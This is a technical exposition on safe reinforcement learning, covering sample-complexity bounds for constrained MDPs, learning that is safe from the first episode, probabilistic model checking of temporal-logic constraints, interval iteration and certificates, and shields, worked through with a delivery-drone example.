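The earlier choice between a narrow street and a detour shows why the agent randomises. The street has an expected cost of 0.2, the detour has none, and the limit is 0.1. Suppose the street also earns one more unit of reward than the detour. When the penalty per unit of cost is below 5, the best policy takes the street, which exceeds the limit, so the penalty rises. Once the penalty is above 5, the best policy takes the detour and the penalty falls again, so it hovers around 5 while the policy keeps switching.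 Neither route alone is optimal under the limit, but choosing at random among the policies in this sequence takes the street about half the time and meets the limit.

Subtracting a bonus from the cost encourages exploration. An agent that assumed the worst about every untried action might never try the ones that the best safe policy needs. With the bonus subtracted, the estimated cost of $\pi^*$ is no higher than its true cost, so the agent does not rule it out by mistake. But this optimism also makes the agent underestimate danger most where it has the least data. Before the first episode, for example, the algorithm sets the estimated cost of every policy to zero.

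### From estimation error to a bound on violation

Let $\hat C_k$ be the estimated cost of the policy in episode $k$. Its excess over the true limit splits into an estimation error, an optimisation error and the shift in the limit:

$$V_c^{\pi_k}-b=\underbrace{\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\hat C_k\big)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\big(\hat C_k-b'\big)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\big(b'-b\big)}_{\text{shift}}.$$

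The optimisation error arises because the agent adjusts the price only a finite number of times. More computation reduces it, without any more flights.

The estimation error is roughly the sum of the bonuses that the agent meets on its way, and the main part of each bonus is $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}/N}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{N}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum \mathrm{Var}}\;\cdot\sqrt{\sum\frac1N}.$$

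The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so the variances within one episode add up to at most about $H^2$, and over $K$ episodes to $KH^2$. For each combination of state, action and step, the terms $1/N$ add up like $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, which grows only logarithmically. There are $SAH$ combinations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total estimation error is therefore at most

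$$\sqrt{KH^2\cdot SAH}=\sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, this bounds both the extra cost and the lost reward that result from errors in the model.

Now suppose the final policy may exceed the limit by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and may earn up to $\varepsilon$ less than $\pi^*$. This is called relaxed feasibility. The average estimation error per episode is $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, and it falls to about $\varepsilon$ after

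$$K\approx\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Liu, Li and Yang prove this rate with $\tau=\varepsilon/2$.

Strict feasibility means that the final policy may still earn up to $\varepsilon$ less than $\pi^*$ but may not exceed the limit at all. The safety margin $\Delta$ now has to absorb the whole estimation error, which takes about $SAH^3/\Delta^2$ episodes. A large margin would make learning quick, but it would also exclude good policies. The Slater constant $\zeta$ determines how much reward the margin costs. The safest policy has an expected cost of $b-\zeta$. If the agent used it in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes and $\pi^*$ in the rest, its expected cost would be at most $b-\Delta$. It would lose at most $H$ units of reward in each episode with the safest policy, or $H\Delta/\zeta$ on average. To keep this loss below $\varepsilon/2$, the margin can be at most

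$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

Substituting this margin gives the rate for strict feasibility:

$$K\approx\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

Allowing no violation, rather than a small one, therefore multiplies the number of episodes needed by $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 20 steps per episode ($H=20$), the factor is 100 at $\zeta=2$ and 10,000 at $\zeta=0.2$. When $\zeta$ is small, even the safest policy barely meets the limit, so the agent has to measure costs very precisely. For $\varepsilon=1$ and $\zeta=0.2$, the margin is 0.005 unsafe steps per episode.

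For a small task with 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon=1$, the formulas give 4 million episodes for relaxed feasibility and 400 million for strict feasibility at $\zeta=2$. The true requirements are higher because the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ in the bonus are about 51 and 60. These results are useful for comparing problems, but not for planning a test programme.

Costs cannot be negative, so the Slater constant $\zeta$ cannot exceed the limit $b$, and a strict limit on risk makes $\zeta$ small. If the drone may have at most 0.01 expected violations in a 600-step flight, the factor $H^2/\zeta^2$ is at least 3.6 billion.

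### Lower bounds and other settings

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Some MDPs require on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes even without constraints, so a constraint that the agent may slightly exceed does not worsen the rate. For strict feasibility, Liu, Li and Yang use a lower bound that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved in 2022 for agents with a simulator, which can sample the next state from any state and action. Learning from whole episodes cannot be easier, because an agent with a simulator could generate those episodes itself.

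Related results replace one assumption at a time:

- Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, allow $m$ constraints.
- Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, allow very many states. They assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of $n$ known features.
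- Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study tasks that never end, where the limit applies to the long-run average cost per step.

All three assume a simulator, so their bounds count simulated transitions instead of episodes. In the table, $H$ is the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ for tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$, and $M$ measures how long the starting state continues to matter.

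| Setting | Final policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ | Final policy may not exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Finite model, learning from episodes (Liu, Li and Yang) | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| $m$ constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | $m\,SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ | $m^3SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
| $n$ linear features (Liu, Yang and Vaswani) | $n^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | $n^2H^6/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
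| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | $SAM/\varepsilon^2$ | $SAM/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |

The factor $1/\zeta^2$ appears in every strict bound, and Wei and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in their setting. The strict bound for several constraints also grows with the cube of their number, which matters for any realistic constraint set because ten constraints would multiply the bound by 1,000. This cubic factor is only part of an upper bound, so a better algorithm or proof may reduce it.

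### Violations before the final policy

Strict feasibility guarantees that the policy the algorithm returns satisfies the constraints, but it allows violations during learning. The optimistic cost estimates make early violations likely. The proof bounds only the net violation, which can reach zero because later, more cautious episodes offset earlier violations.

The same offsetting occurs in the returned policy, a mixture that picks one of the $K$ training policies at random before each flight and follows it to the end. Its expected cost is the average of theirs, so it can meet the limit even if half its flights follow a policy that exceeds it, as in the example of the street and the detour.

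*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) addresses both problems with FlexDOME, an algorithm whose safety margin starts large and shrinks as data accumulate. Earlier proofs compared the sum of all margins with the sum of all errors, which works only if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. FlexDOME's margin shrinks no faster than the errors do, so it covers the error in every episode. The algorithm also adds penalty terms that damp the switching between risky and cautious policies, which allows a guarantee for the last policy rather than for a mixture of policies.

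FlexDOME's positive violation grows at most logarithmically with the number of episodes, $K$. Two earlier algorithms with guarantees for the last policy had violation bounds of $K^{6/7}$ and $K^{0.93}$, which are about 139,000 and 380,000 after a million episodes, ignoring constants. But FlexDOME learns slowly, with a regret bound of $K^{5/6}$, or 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for algorithms that achieve $\sqrt K$.

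### No room to spare, and costs that change

Slater's condition requires some policy to stay below the limit by a margin $\zeta > 0$. The condition fails whenever the limit is zero, as in a rule that the drone must never enter the buffer. This is a problem for primal-dual algorithms because the Lagrange multiplier they need can be as large as $H/\zeta$, which grows without bound as $\zeta$ approaches zero.

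*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that does not need Slater's condition. In each episode, the algorithm chooses among the policies that could satisfy the constraints, given the uncertainty in its estimates. When costs come from a fixed distribution, both regret and positive violation grow as $\sqrt K$, even if $\zeta$ is zero. The previous algorithm of this kind had a bound of $K^{3/4}$ without Slater's condition.

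Costs may also change from one episode to the next, for example when authorities close different areas to drones each day. In the adversarial setting, an opponent chooses the costs, which covers the worst case. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and colleagues that no learner can guarantee that both its regret and its violation grow more slowly than $K$, even with a single state. This result applies when regret is measured against the best policy in hindsight that satisfies the constraints on average. Such a policy may exceed the limit early and make up for it later, but a learner cannot know in advance whether later costs will let it do the same.

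One way around this result is to compare the learner only with policies that satisfy the limit in every episode, a less demanding standard that Zhu and colleagues use. The weight their algorithm gives to cost rises after each violation and never falls, so a run of safe episodes does not reduce the penalty for the next violation. They achieve $\sqrt K$ bounds on both regret and positive violation, without Slater's condition or a known safe policy. However, they assume that after each episode the learner sees the cost of every action in every state, including actions it did not take.

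Stradi and colleagues instead aim for a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward achievable without constraints, where $\rho$ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every state it visits and in every episode. With costs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a margin of 0.25 guarantees about 20% of that reward, and even the largest possible margin guarantees only half. Their bound for changing costs also applies to net violation.

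### Safety from the first episode

None of these algorithms prevents a violation in the first episode, because an agent without data cannot distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the existence of a strictly safe policy does not help unless the agent can identify it. Proofs of safety from the start therefore assume that the agent is given such a policy and an upper bound $\beta<b$ on its expected cost. For autonomous driving, Li and colleagues suggest using a conservative rule-based controller with strict speed limits as this policy.

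The agent then mixes this baseline policy with the one it wants to try. Let $w$ be an upper bound on the expected cost of the new policy, based on the data so far. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, use a rule that selects the new policy with probability

$$\frac{b-\beta}{w-\beta}$$

if $w$ exceeds $b$, and selects the baseline otherwise. The expected cost of the episode is then at most $b$. If $w$ is already within the limit, the agent can use the new policy every time.

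Suppose the drone's limit is 0.1 expected unsafe seconds per flight and the baseline policy averages at most 0.05. With no data, the new policy might spend all 600 seconds of a flight in the buffer, so the agent can try it on only one flight in about 12,000. Once the agent has enough data to establish that the new policy's expected unsafe time is at most 1 second per flight, it can use that policy on one flight in 19. If the bound falls to 0.15 seconds, it can use the policy on half of its flights.

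Here too, randomising does not make the risky flights any safer, because the new policy may be far over the limit when the agent selects it. If a single collision is unacceptable, the agent needs a safeguard on each action, such as a shield.

Safety from the start also slows learning, especially if the baseline has little room to spare. Let $\zeta_0=b-\beta$ be its known margin, which is at most $\zeta$. Earlier regret bounds grew as $\sqrt K/\zeta_0$ or worse. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first uses the baseline to search safely for a policy with a margin of at least $\zeta/2$, and then makes that policy the new baseline. Its regret is of the order

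$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta}+\frac{1}{\zeta_0\,\zeta}.$$

With $\zeta_0=0.01$, $\zeta=0.5$ and a million episodes, this is 2,200, compared with 100,000 for $\sqrt K/\zeta_0$, ignoring other factors.

They also prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on this dependence. To derive the term $1/(\zeta_0\zeta)$, they consider two worlds that differ only in which of two promising actions is safe. Any policy that is safe in both worlds can give these actions a total probability of only about $\zeta_0/\zeta$. Each trial of one of these actions yields information of order $\zeta^2$, so an episode yields about $\zeta_0\zeta$ on average. The agent therefore needs about $1/(\zeta_0\zeta)$ episodes to find out which world it is in before it can use the better action freely.

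Li and colleagues extend safety from the start of learning to agents with several objectives, such as a drone that should be both fast and quiet. Their algorithm needs the best value that a safe policy could reach on each objective separately, so it runs an extra exploratory policy for each one. These policies must also satisfy the constraints. A second version explores once and can then compute a safe policy for any weighting of the objectives without exploring again. In both versions the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, but when the constraints limit total cost, the bound on the shortfall contains the factor $(H/\zeta_0)^2$, which is 144 million for the drone with a margin of 0.05.

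They also show that an agent that knows a safe policy but not its cost can still avoid all violations by running that policy repeatedly until it has a reliable estimate of the cost. If the agent doesn't know a safe policy, it has to search for one, and the total violation is constant instead of zero. That constant can be large. For an earlier algorithm that also starts without a safe policy, Zuo and Stradi list a positive violation of order $1/\zeta^4$, which is 10,000 at $\zeta=0.1$.

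An agent can avoid randomly trying unsafe policies by moving away from the baseline in small steps. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a barrier to the objective, a penalty that grows steeply as a policy approaches a constraint limit. Each update may use at most half of the safety margin established from the data. With high probability, every policy the agent tries then individually satisfies the constraints by at least a fixed margin. Because this minimum stays the same throughout training, the developer can decide in advance how many samples to collect for each update.

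## What does formal verification of a constraint set involve?

The bounds so far come from data, because neither the tester nor the learner knew the transition probabilities. If an engineer knows them, for example from a physical model, a computer can calculate the risk over every possible flight, including flights too rare to appear in any test. This method, called probabilistic model checking, needs a specification, which is a constraint written in a formal language so that every run of the system either satisfies or violates it.

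A drone on a map divided into cells might have two requirements. Under the building rule, it must never enter a building cell. Under the landing rule, it must land within three steps after a low-battery signal. A real deadline would be longer, but three steps keep the example small.

### From English to temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of states. Each state carries labels such as *building*, *low* or *landed*, and a formula combines the labels with operators for time. $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step, $F\varphi$ that it holds now or at some later step, and $X\varphi$ that it holds at the next step. $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds until then. The two rules become

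$$G\,\neg\text{building}$$

$$G\big(\text{low}\rightarrow(\text{landed}\lor X\,\text{landed}\lor XX\,\text{landed}\lor XXX\,\text{landed})\big).$$

LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so a flight that has ended counts as staying in its last state forever.

Writing the formula exposes choices that the English leaves open, such as whether the three steps run from the first signal or the latest when the signal repeats at every step. Counting from the latest would let the drone stay in the air for as long as the signal kept repeating. In the formula, every signal starts its own deadline, so the drone must meet the earliest one.

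Engineers can write requirements in a restricted form of English and use FRET, an open-source tool from NASA Ames, to translate them into temporal logic (*Monitoring ROS2*, 2022). Each sentence follows the template "scope condition component shall timing response" (*Why just FRET when you can Refactor?*, 2022). For the landing rule, the condition is the low-battery signal, the component is the drone, the timing is "within three steps" and the response is to be on the ground. FRET also diagrams each requirement's meaning, so that its author can check whether the formula matches what they meant.

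### Safety and liveness

Both rules are safety properties, which means that any run that violates one of them has a finite beginning that makes the violation certain, whatever the drone does later. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such a beginning a bad prefix. A bad prefix for the building rule ends when the drone enters a building cell, and one for the landing rule ends when the drone is still in the air three steps after a signal.

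"The drone eventually delivers the parcel", or $F\,\text{delivered}$, is a liveness property. No finite flight record violates it, because the delivery could always come later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because if the parcel is still undelivered at step 601, the drone has permanently violated "deliver within 600 steps". Formulas that use only labels, negated labels, "and", "or", $X$ and $G$ always express safety properties. The landing rule has this form because "if low, then landed in time" means "not low, or landed in time".

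Liveness properties need more complex methods because the checker has to examine what the system can keep doing forever. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the computation needed to check an MDP against the full logic of the tool PRISM grows polynomially with the size of the MDP but doubly exponentially with the size of the formula.

### An automaton that detects the first violation

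Every formula in the safety fragment has a finite automaton that reads the labels step by step and enters a state, here called Violated, as soon as it has read a bad prefix. The automaton for the landing rule only has to store the number of steps remaining.

| Current state | Drone on the ground | In the air, no signal | In the air, low-battery signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | 3 steps left |
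| 3 steps left | No deadline | 2 steps left | 2 steps left |
| 2 steps left | No deadline | 1 step left | 1 step left |
| 1 step left | No deadline | Violated | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

To include the building rule, we send the automaton to Violated from any state when it reads *building*. Five states therefore cover both rules.

The next step combines the automaton with the MDP. A state of the combined model, the product MDP, is a pair $(s,q)$ of a drone state and an automaton state. The drone moves with its usual probabilities, and the automaton reads the label of the new state:

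$$P\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $L(s')$ is the set of labels of $s'$, and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition table. Suppose the drone has two steps left and tries to land, which works with probability 0.9. The product then moves to "on the ground, no deadline" with probability 0.9 and to "in the air, 1 step left" with probability 0.1.

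A product state is bad if its automaton part is Violated. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{the run satisfies the specification}) = 1-\Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{the product reaches a bad state}).$$

The automaton has only one possible next state for each label it reads, so each run of the drone corresponds to exactly one run of the product, with the same probability. A run violates the specification exactly when it has a bad prefix, and the automaton enters Violated at the end of that prefix and never otherwise. The violating runs are therefore exactly those that reach a bad state.

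This theorem reduces a requirement about whole histories to a question about reaching certain states. It also shows what the policy needs to remember. A drone over a park can continue to a better landing place if it has three steps left, but must land immediately if it has only one. A policy based only on the drone's position cannot distinguish these cases. There is always a policy based only on the current product state that achieves the lowest possible risk.

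### Checking the set itself

Before computing any risk, one should check that the constraints are consistent, meaning that at least one run satisfies all of them. Suppose a noise rule requires the drone to stay above 60 metres at all times, and another rule requires it to be on the ground by step 600. Each is easy to satisfy separately, but no flight satisfies both. The author of the noise rule presumably meant to exempt take-off and landing. A program can find such conflicts by building one automaton for the whole set and searching for an endless path that avoids Violated. If no such path exists, the constraints conflict.

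Consistency is a weak test, because the run that satisfies every constraint may depend on favourable events in the environment. A set is realisable if some policy satisfies every constraint in it whatever the environment does. Suppose we add two rules to the landing rule. The depot rule allows the drone to land only at its depot, and the delivery rule requires it to reach a customer five moves away within 20 steps. These three rules are consistent, because a flight without a low-battery signal can satisfy them all. But the signal may arrive while the drone is at the customer's house, too far from the depot to land there in time, so the set is not realisable.

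Any two of these rules are realisable together, at least in still air. The drone can obey the landing and depot rules by staying within two moves of the depot, the landing and delivery rules by flying in short hops, and the depot and delivery rules by flying straight to the customer and back. Checking the constraints one by one or in pairs would therefore miss the conflict among all three.

Goodall and colleagues give a specification with the same structure for the video game Seaquest. The player's submarine must never run out of oxygen and, once it has dived, may surface only with a rescued diver on board. If no diver appears before the oxygen runs out, no policy can obey both rules.

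*Plenty to FRET About* (2026) applies these checks to a robot that helps people dress. FRET split the requirements into connected groups and passed them to Kind 2, a model checker, which found conflicts. Checks timed out for some groups in the category on team capabilities and authority, and three errors arose because the requirements did not specify the initial state. The engineers had to repeat the check after changing a requirement, since a change can create a conflict elsewhere.

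For requirements with a probability attached, FRET drops the probability and checks only the LTL part, so it treats a rule that must hold in 99% of flights as one that must always hold. The check can therefore report a conflict even when a policy could satisfy the rules within the risk limit. For example, if the low-battery signal arrives far from the depot in only one flight in 1,000, a policy can satisfy the three drone rules with a risk limit of 1%.

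A constraint can also hold vacuously. For example, if a modelling error prevents the battery from ever running low, every policy satisfies the landing rule. A verifier can detect this by replacing the required response with an impossible one. If the altered rule also holds, the low-battery signal never occurs in the model.

A subtler version of the problem arises when constraints are probabilistic. If the battery runs low in 0.5% of flights, a policy that always ignores the low-battery signal violates the landing rule in at most 0.5% of flights, so it meets a 1% risk limit. A limit on the probability of a violation *given* a signal would exclude this policy. None of these checks can reveal a harm that the constraint set omits.

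### Computing the safe set

The table below describes a product MDP small enough to solve by hand. The only bad state is the wall.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Stay | Depot |
| Yard | Go home | Depot |
| Yard | Fly on | Street |
| Street | Turn back | Yard (90%) or alley (10%) |
| Street | Cut across | Depot (90%) or wall (10%) |
| Alley | Fly out | Street (50%) or wall (50%) |

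To find the states from which some policy is certain to avoid the wall, we start with all states except the wall and repeatedly remove any state in which every action might lead outside the current set:

1. The set is depot, yard, street and alley. The alley's only action might hit the wall, so we remove the alley. The street survives this round, because turning back leads only to the yard or the alley.
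2. The set is depot, yard and street. Turning back might now lead to the alley, which is no longer in the set, and cutting across might hit the wall. We remove the street.
3. The set is depot and yard. The drone can go home from the yard and stay at the depot, so nothing changes and the procedure stops.

The result is the safe set for a risk limit of zero. The procedure traces danger backwards through the graph, so it finds states such as the street, which is unsafe only because of where its actions can lead. A shield uses the same set to decide which actions to block.

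The safe set depends on which next states are possible, not on their probabilities. The street would remain outside it even if the chance of being blown into the alley fell from 10% to one in a billion. The computation therefore treats gusts and signals as if an opponent chose them. A set of safety constraints is realisable exactly when the starting state of the product belongs to the safe set.

### The smallest probability of a violation

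With a positive risk limit, the probabilities do matter. Let $v_n(s)$ be the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching a bad state from $s$ within $n$ steps. It is always 1 for bad states and starts at 0 for the others. Value iteration then computes

$$v_{n+1}(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_n(s').$$

We replace the minimum with a policy's action probabilities to check that policy, or with the maximum to check that every policy is safe.

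Turning back is the better action from the street. If $x$ is the eventual risk from the street and $y$ the risk from the alley, then $x=0.1y$ and $y=0.5x+0.5$, which gives $x=1/19$, or about 5.26%, and $y=10/19$, or about 52.6%. The safe set therefore contains the depot, the yard and the street at a risk limit of 6%, but excludes the street at 5%.

For a flight of 600 steps, 600 rounds of value iteration give the exact answer, apart from rounding. Without a time limit, the values rise towards the true risk but may never reach it, so the program needs a rule for when to stop.

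### Why ordinary stopping rules fail

The usual rule is to stop when no value changes between rounds by more than a small tolerance, often one in a million. But a small change does not imply a small error. Suppose a hovering drone hits a wall with probability 3 in 10 million at each step, lands safely with probability 1 in 10 million, and otherwise keeps hovering. Its chance of eventually hitting the wall is 75%. The first round raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000003, which is below the tolerance, so the program stops and reports almost no risk.

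Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, found a milder case of the same error in the two best-known probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and Storm. On a small MDP where the highest probability of reaching a target was exactly 0.75, both tools returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of one in a million, an error about 25,000 times the tolerance. Estimates that rise from zero always err on the low side, so they understate the risk when the target is a bad state such as a collision.

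Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and decreases. The true risk always lies between the two sequences, so the error is at most the gap between them. For the example, with the depot and yard fixed at 0, the bounds are as follows.

| Round | Street: lower bound | Street: upper bound | Alley: lower bound | Alley: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
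| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.0525 | 0.055 | 0.525 | 0.5275 |
| 5 | 0.0525 | 0.05275 | 0.52625 | 0.5275 |

An ordinary stopping rule with a tolerance of 0.03 would stop after round 3, report a risk of 0.05 for the street and wrongly accept a 5% limit. The upper bound of 0.055 shows that the risk could still be above the limit. The lower bound in round 4 shows that no policy can get the risk below 5.25%, so the limit cannot be met.

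The program must fix the risks of the depot and yard at 0 because the depot's equation sets its risk equal to itself. Every number satisfies that equation, so an upper bound that started at 1 would stay there, and the bounds for the yard, street and alley would stay at 1 too. For minimum probabilities, computing the zero-risk states first is enough, as Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) explain in *Optimistic Value Iteration*. For maximum probabilities, the program must also merge each end component, a group of states in which a policy can circulate forever, into a single state.

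Guaranteeing a sound result takes more time. On the example with the answer 0.75, interval iteration gave a correct result but needed about 300,000 rounds. Later methods, including Quatmann and Katoen's, often need fewer.

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) report in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the published pseudocode of one sound algorithm contained an omission that affected one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that one tool's interval iteration for expected rewards never finished on some inputs. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify interval iteration from the mathematics down to low-level code. The code rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval still contains the true value despite rounding errors.

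### The certificate argument

Instead of trusting a program that computes a bound, one can ask it for evidence that is easy to check. Suppose a function $V$ assigns a number to each state and has three properties:

- $V(s)=1$ for every bad state.
- $V(s)\ge 0$ for every state.
- From every state that is not bad, $V$ does not rise in expectation under the policy, so $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t]\le V(s_t)$.

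Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s_0$ is at most $V(s_0)$, and $V$ is a certificate of this bound.

To prove it, let $\tau$ be the step at which the run first reaches a bad state, with $\tau=\infty$ if it never does. Now freeze the run at that step, and let $M_t=V(s_{\min(t,\tau)})$. Before step $\tau$, $M_t$ does not rise in expectation, and afterwards it stays constant. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[M_t]\le V(s_0)$ for every $t$. If the run has reached a bad state by step $t$, then $M_t=1$, and otherwise $M_t\ge0$. It follows that

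$$\Pr(\tau\le t)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[M_t]\;\le\;V(s_0).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. As $t$ grows, the left-hand side rises to the probability of ever reaching a bad state, so the same bound holds for a flight of any length.

For the street example, take the policy that turns back, flies out and goes home, and set $V$ to 0 for the depot and yard, 0.06 for the street, 0.55 for the alley and 1 for the wall. From the street, the expected next value is $0.1\times0.55=0.055$, which is below 0.06. From the alley, it is $0.5\times0.06+0.5\times1=0.53$, which is below 0.55. The risk from the street is therefore at most 6%, and anyone can confirm this without knowing how the values were found. Lower values of 0.05 for the street and 0.52 for the alley would fail, because $0.1\times0.52=0.052$ is more than 0.05. The argument also works with infinitely many states, so researchers also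 train neural networks as certificates for continuous environments.

The upper bounds in interval iteration are certificates for the policy that picks the minimising actions, at least in exact arithmetic. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) extended Storm to output certificates for both upper and lower bounds, and built a checker that they proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. Ordinary floating-point interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding, but safer rounding and a modified update rule fixed most of them. Together with a method that uses exact fractions, the best version certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems, with limits of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per problem. They also found bugs in their own implementation during development when certificates failed the check.

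The checker takes the MDP as given, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the step that builds the MDP from the engineer's description. A mistake in that step would produce a valid certificate for the wrong model.

### Joint risk across constraints

If a policy violates each of three constraints with probability 1%, its risk of violating at least one is between 1% and 3%, depending on how often the violations coincide. An automaton that combines the constraints enters its Violated state at the first breach of any of them, so a single reachability calculation gives this risk exactly.

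Computing the lowest risk for each constraint separately and adding the results can understate the overall risk, because different policies may achieve those minimums. For example, a drone might have to choose between a short route with a 2% collision risk and a long route with a 2% risk of an empty battery. The lowest collision risk is zero, on the long route, and the lowest battery risk is zero, on the short route, so the sum is zero. But every policy has a 2% chance of violating one of the constraints.

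If each rule has its own risk limit of 1%, the drone can meet both limits only by randomising between the routes, as in a CMDP. The automaton must then record which rule the drone has broken, since a single Violated state would merge the two kinds of failure.

### The size of the model

Every variable in the model multiplies the number of states. A map of 100 by 100 cells with 20 altitudes has 200,000 positions. Adding 100 battery levels and 10 wind conditions gives 200 million states. A landing deadline of 30 steps requires up to 30 countdown values in the automaton, which brings the product to about 6 billion states. In benchmarks by Chatterjee and colleagues, computing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually timed out above 10 million. Further constraints multiply the size again because the combined automaton has to track the progress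 of each one.

Storm and PRISM accept a compact description of the model and a query such as $P_{\min=?}[F\,\text{bad}]$, which returns the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state. Both offer interval iteration, but the user should check which method is running.

A safety abstraction shrinks the model by removing whatever does not affect the constraints. Goodall and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pacman in which the player collects coins and must avoid a ghost. The coins affect the reward but not the constraint, so the safety analysis can drop them. With 20 coins, each either present or collected, this reduces the number of states by a factor of up to about a million.

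Merging states leaves the risk unchanged if they have the same safety labels and each action has the same probability of leading from any of them to a given merged group. A drone model can omit the customer's name, for example, because it has no effect on the flight. Omitting the parcel's weight can make the model unsafe, because a heavier drone takes longer to stop. The model could then classify a state as safe even though a loaded drone cannot avoid the wall from there. A conservative abstraction would instead assume the heaviest parcel for braking, which would forbid some safe flights.

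An abstraction that is valid for computing the safe set may not be enough to check a particular trained policy. If the Pacman player chases coins, its path depends on where they are, so a model without coins cannot be used to predict how often the player meets the ghost. The analyst must either keep the coins in the model or bound the risk of every policy by using the maximum in value iteration, and that bound may be far too pessimistic.

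If the model is still too large but a simulator is available, statistical model checking samples runs instead of examining all of them. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) starts with a uniform prior over the probability that a policy satisfies its specification and updates it after each simulated episode. With this prior, 298 episodes without a violation give 95% confidence that the risk of a violation is at most 1%, one episode fewer than the classical test requires. Sampling avoids the growth in states but, like any other test, has difficulty with rare events, whereas a model checker can compute a risk of one in a million directly from the transition probabilities.

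## Can blocking unsafe actions keep an agent safe while it explores?

If engineers have a model of the environment, they can use it to compute in advance which actions are unsafe. A shield then blocks or replaces those actions while the agent runs. The agent learns by trial and error among the remaining actions, so it is protected from the first episode, whichever learning algorithm it uses.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which describes two types of shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

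Pre-shields are easy to add to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions. Post-shields work with any algorithm, but they can disrupt learning. Suppose the drone chooses to fly on, but the shield sends it home instead and it receives the reward for going home. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the training program must credit that reward to going home. Otherwise the agent wrongly learns that flying on earned the reward.

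### Absolute safety

When the risk limit is zero, the shield needs only the safe set, which model checking provides. It allows an action if every possible next state is in the safe set, and blocks it otherwise. In the small example with a depot, yard, street, alley and wall, only the depot and yard were in the safe set, so from the yard the shield allows the drone to go home and blocks it from flying on to the street.

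This rule is safe because a drone that starts in the safe set can never leave it. The shield allows at least one action in every state in the set, so the drone never gets stuck.

The rule is also fully permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is certain to avoid the wall. The shield blocks only actions that might lead outside the safe set, where every policy has some chance of hitting the wall. A policy that is certain to avoid the wall therefore never attempts a blocked action.

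A fixed shield and the environment together form another MDP, so, as Könighofer and colleagues note, an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs still converges with a shield. Because the shield is fully permissive, the best policy in the shielded MDP is also the best safe policy in the original.

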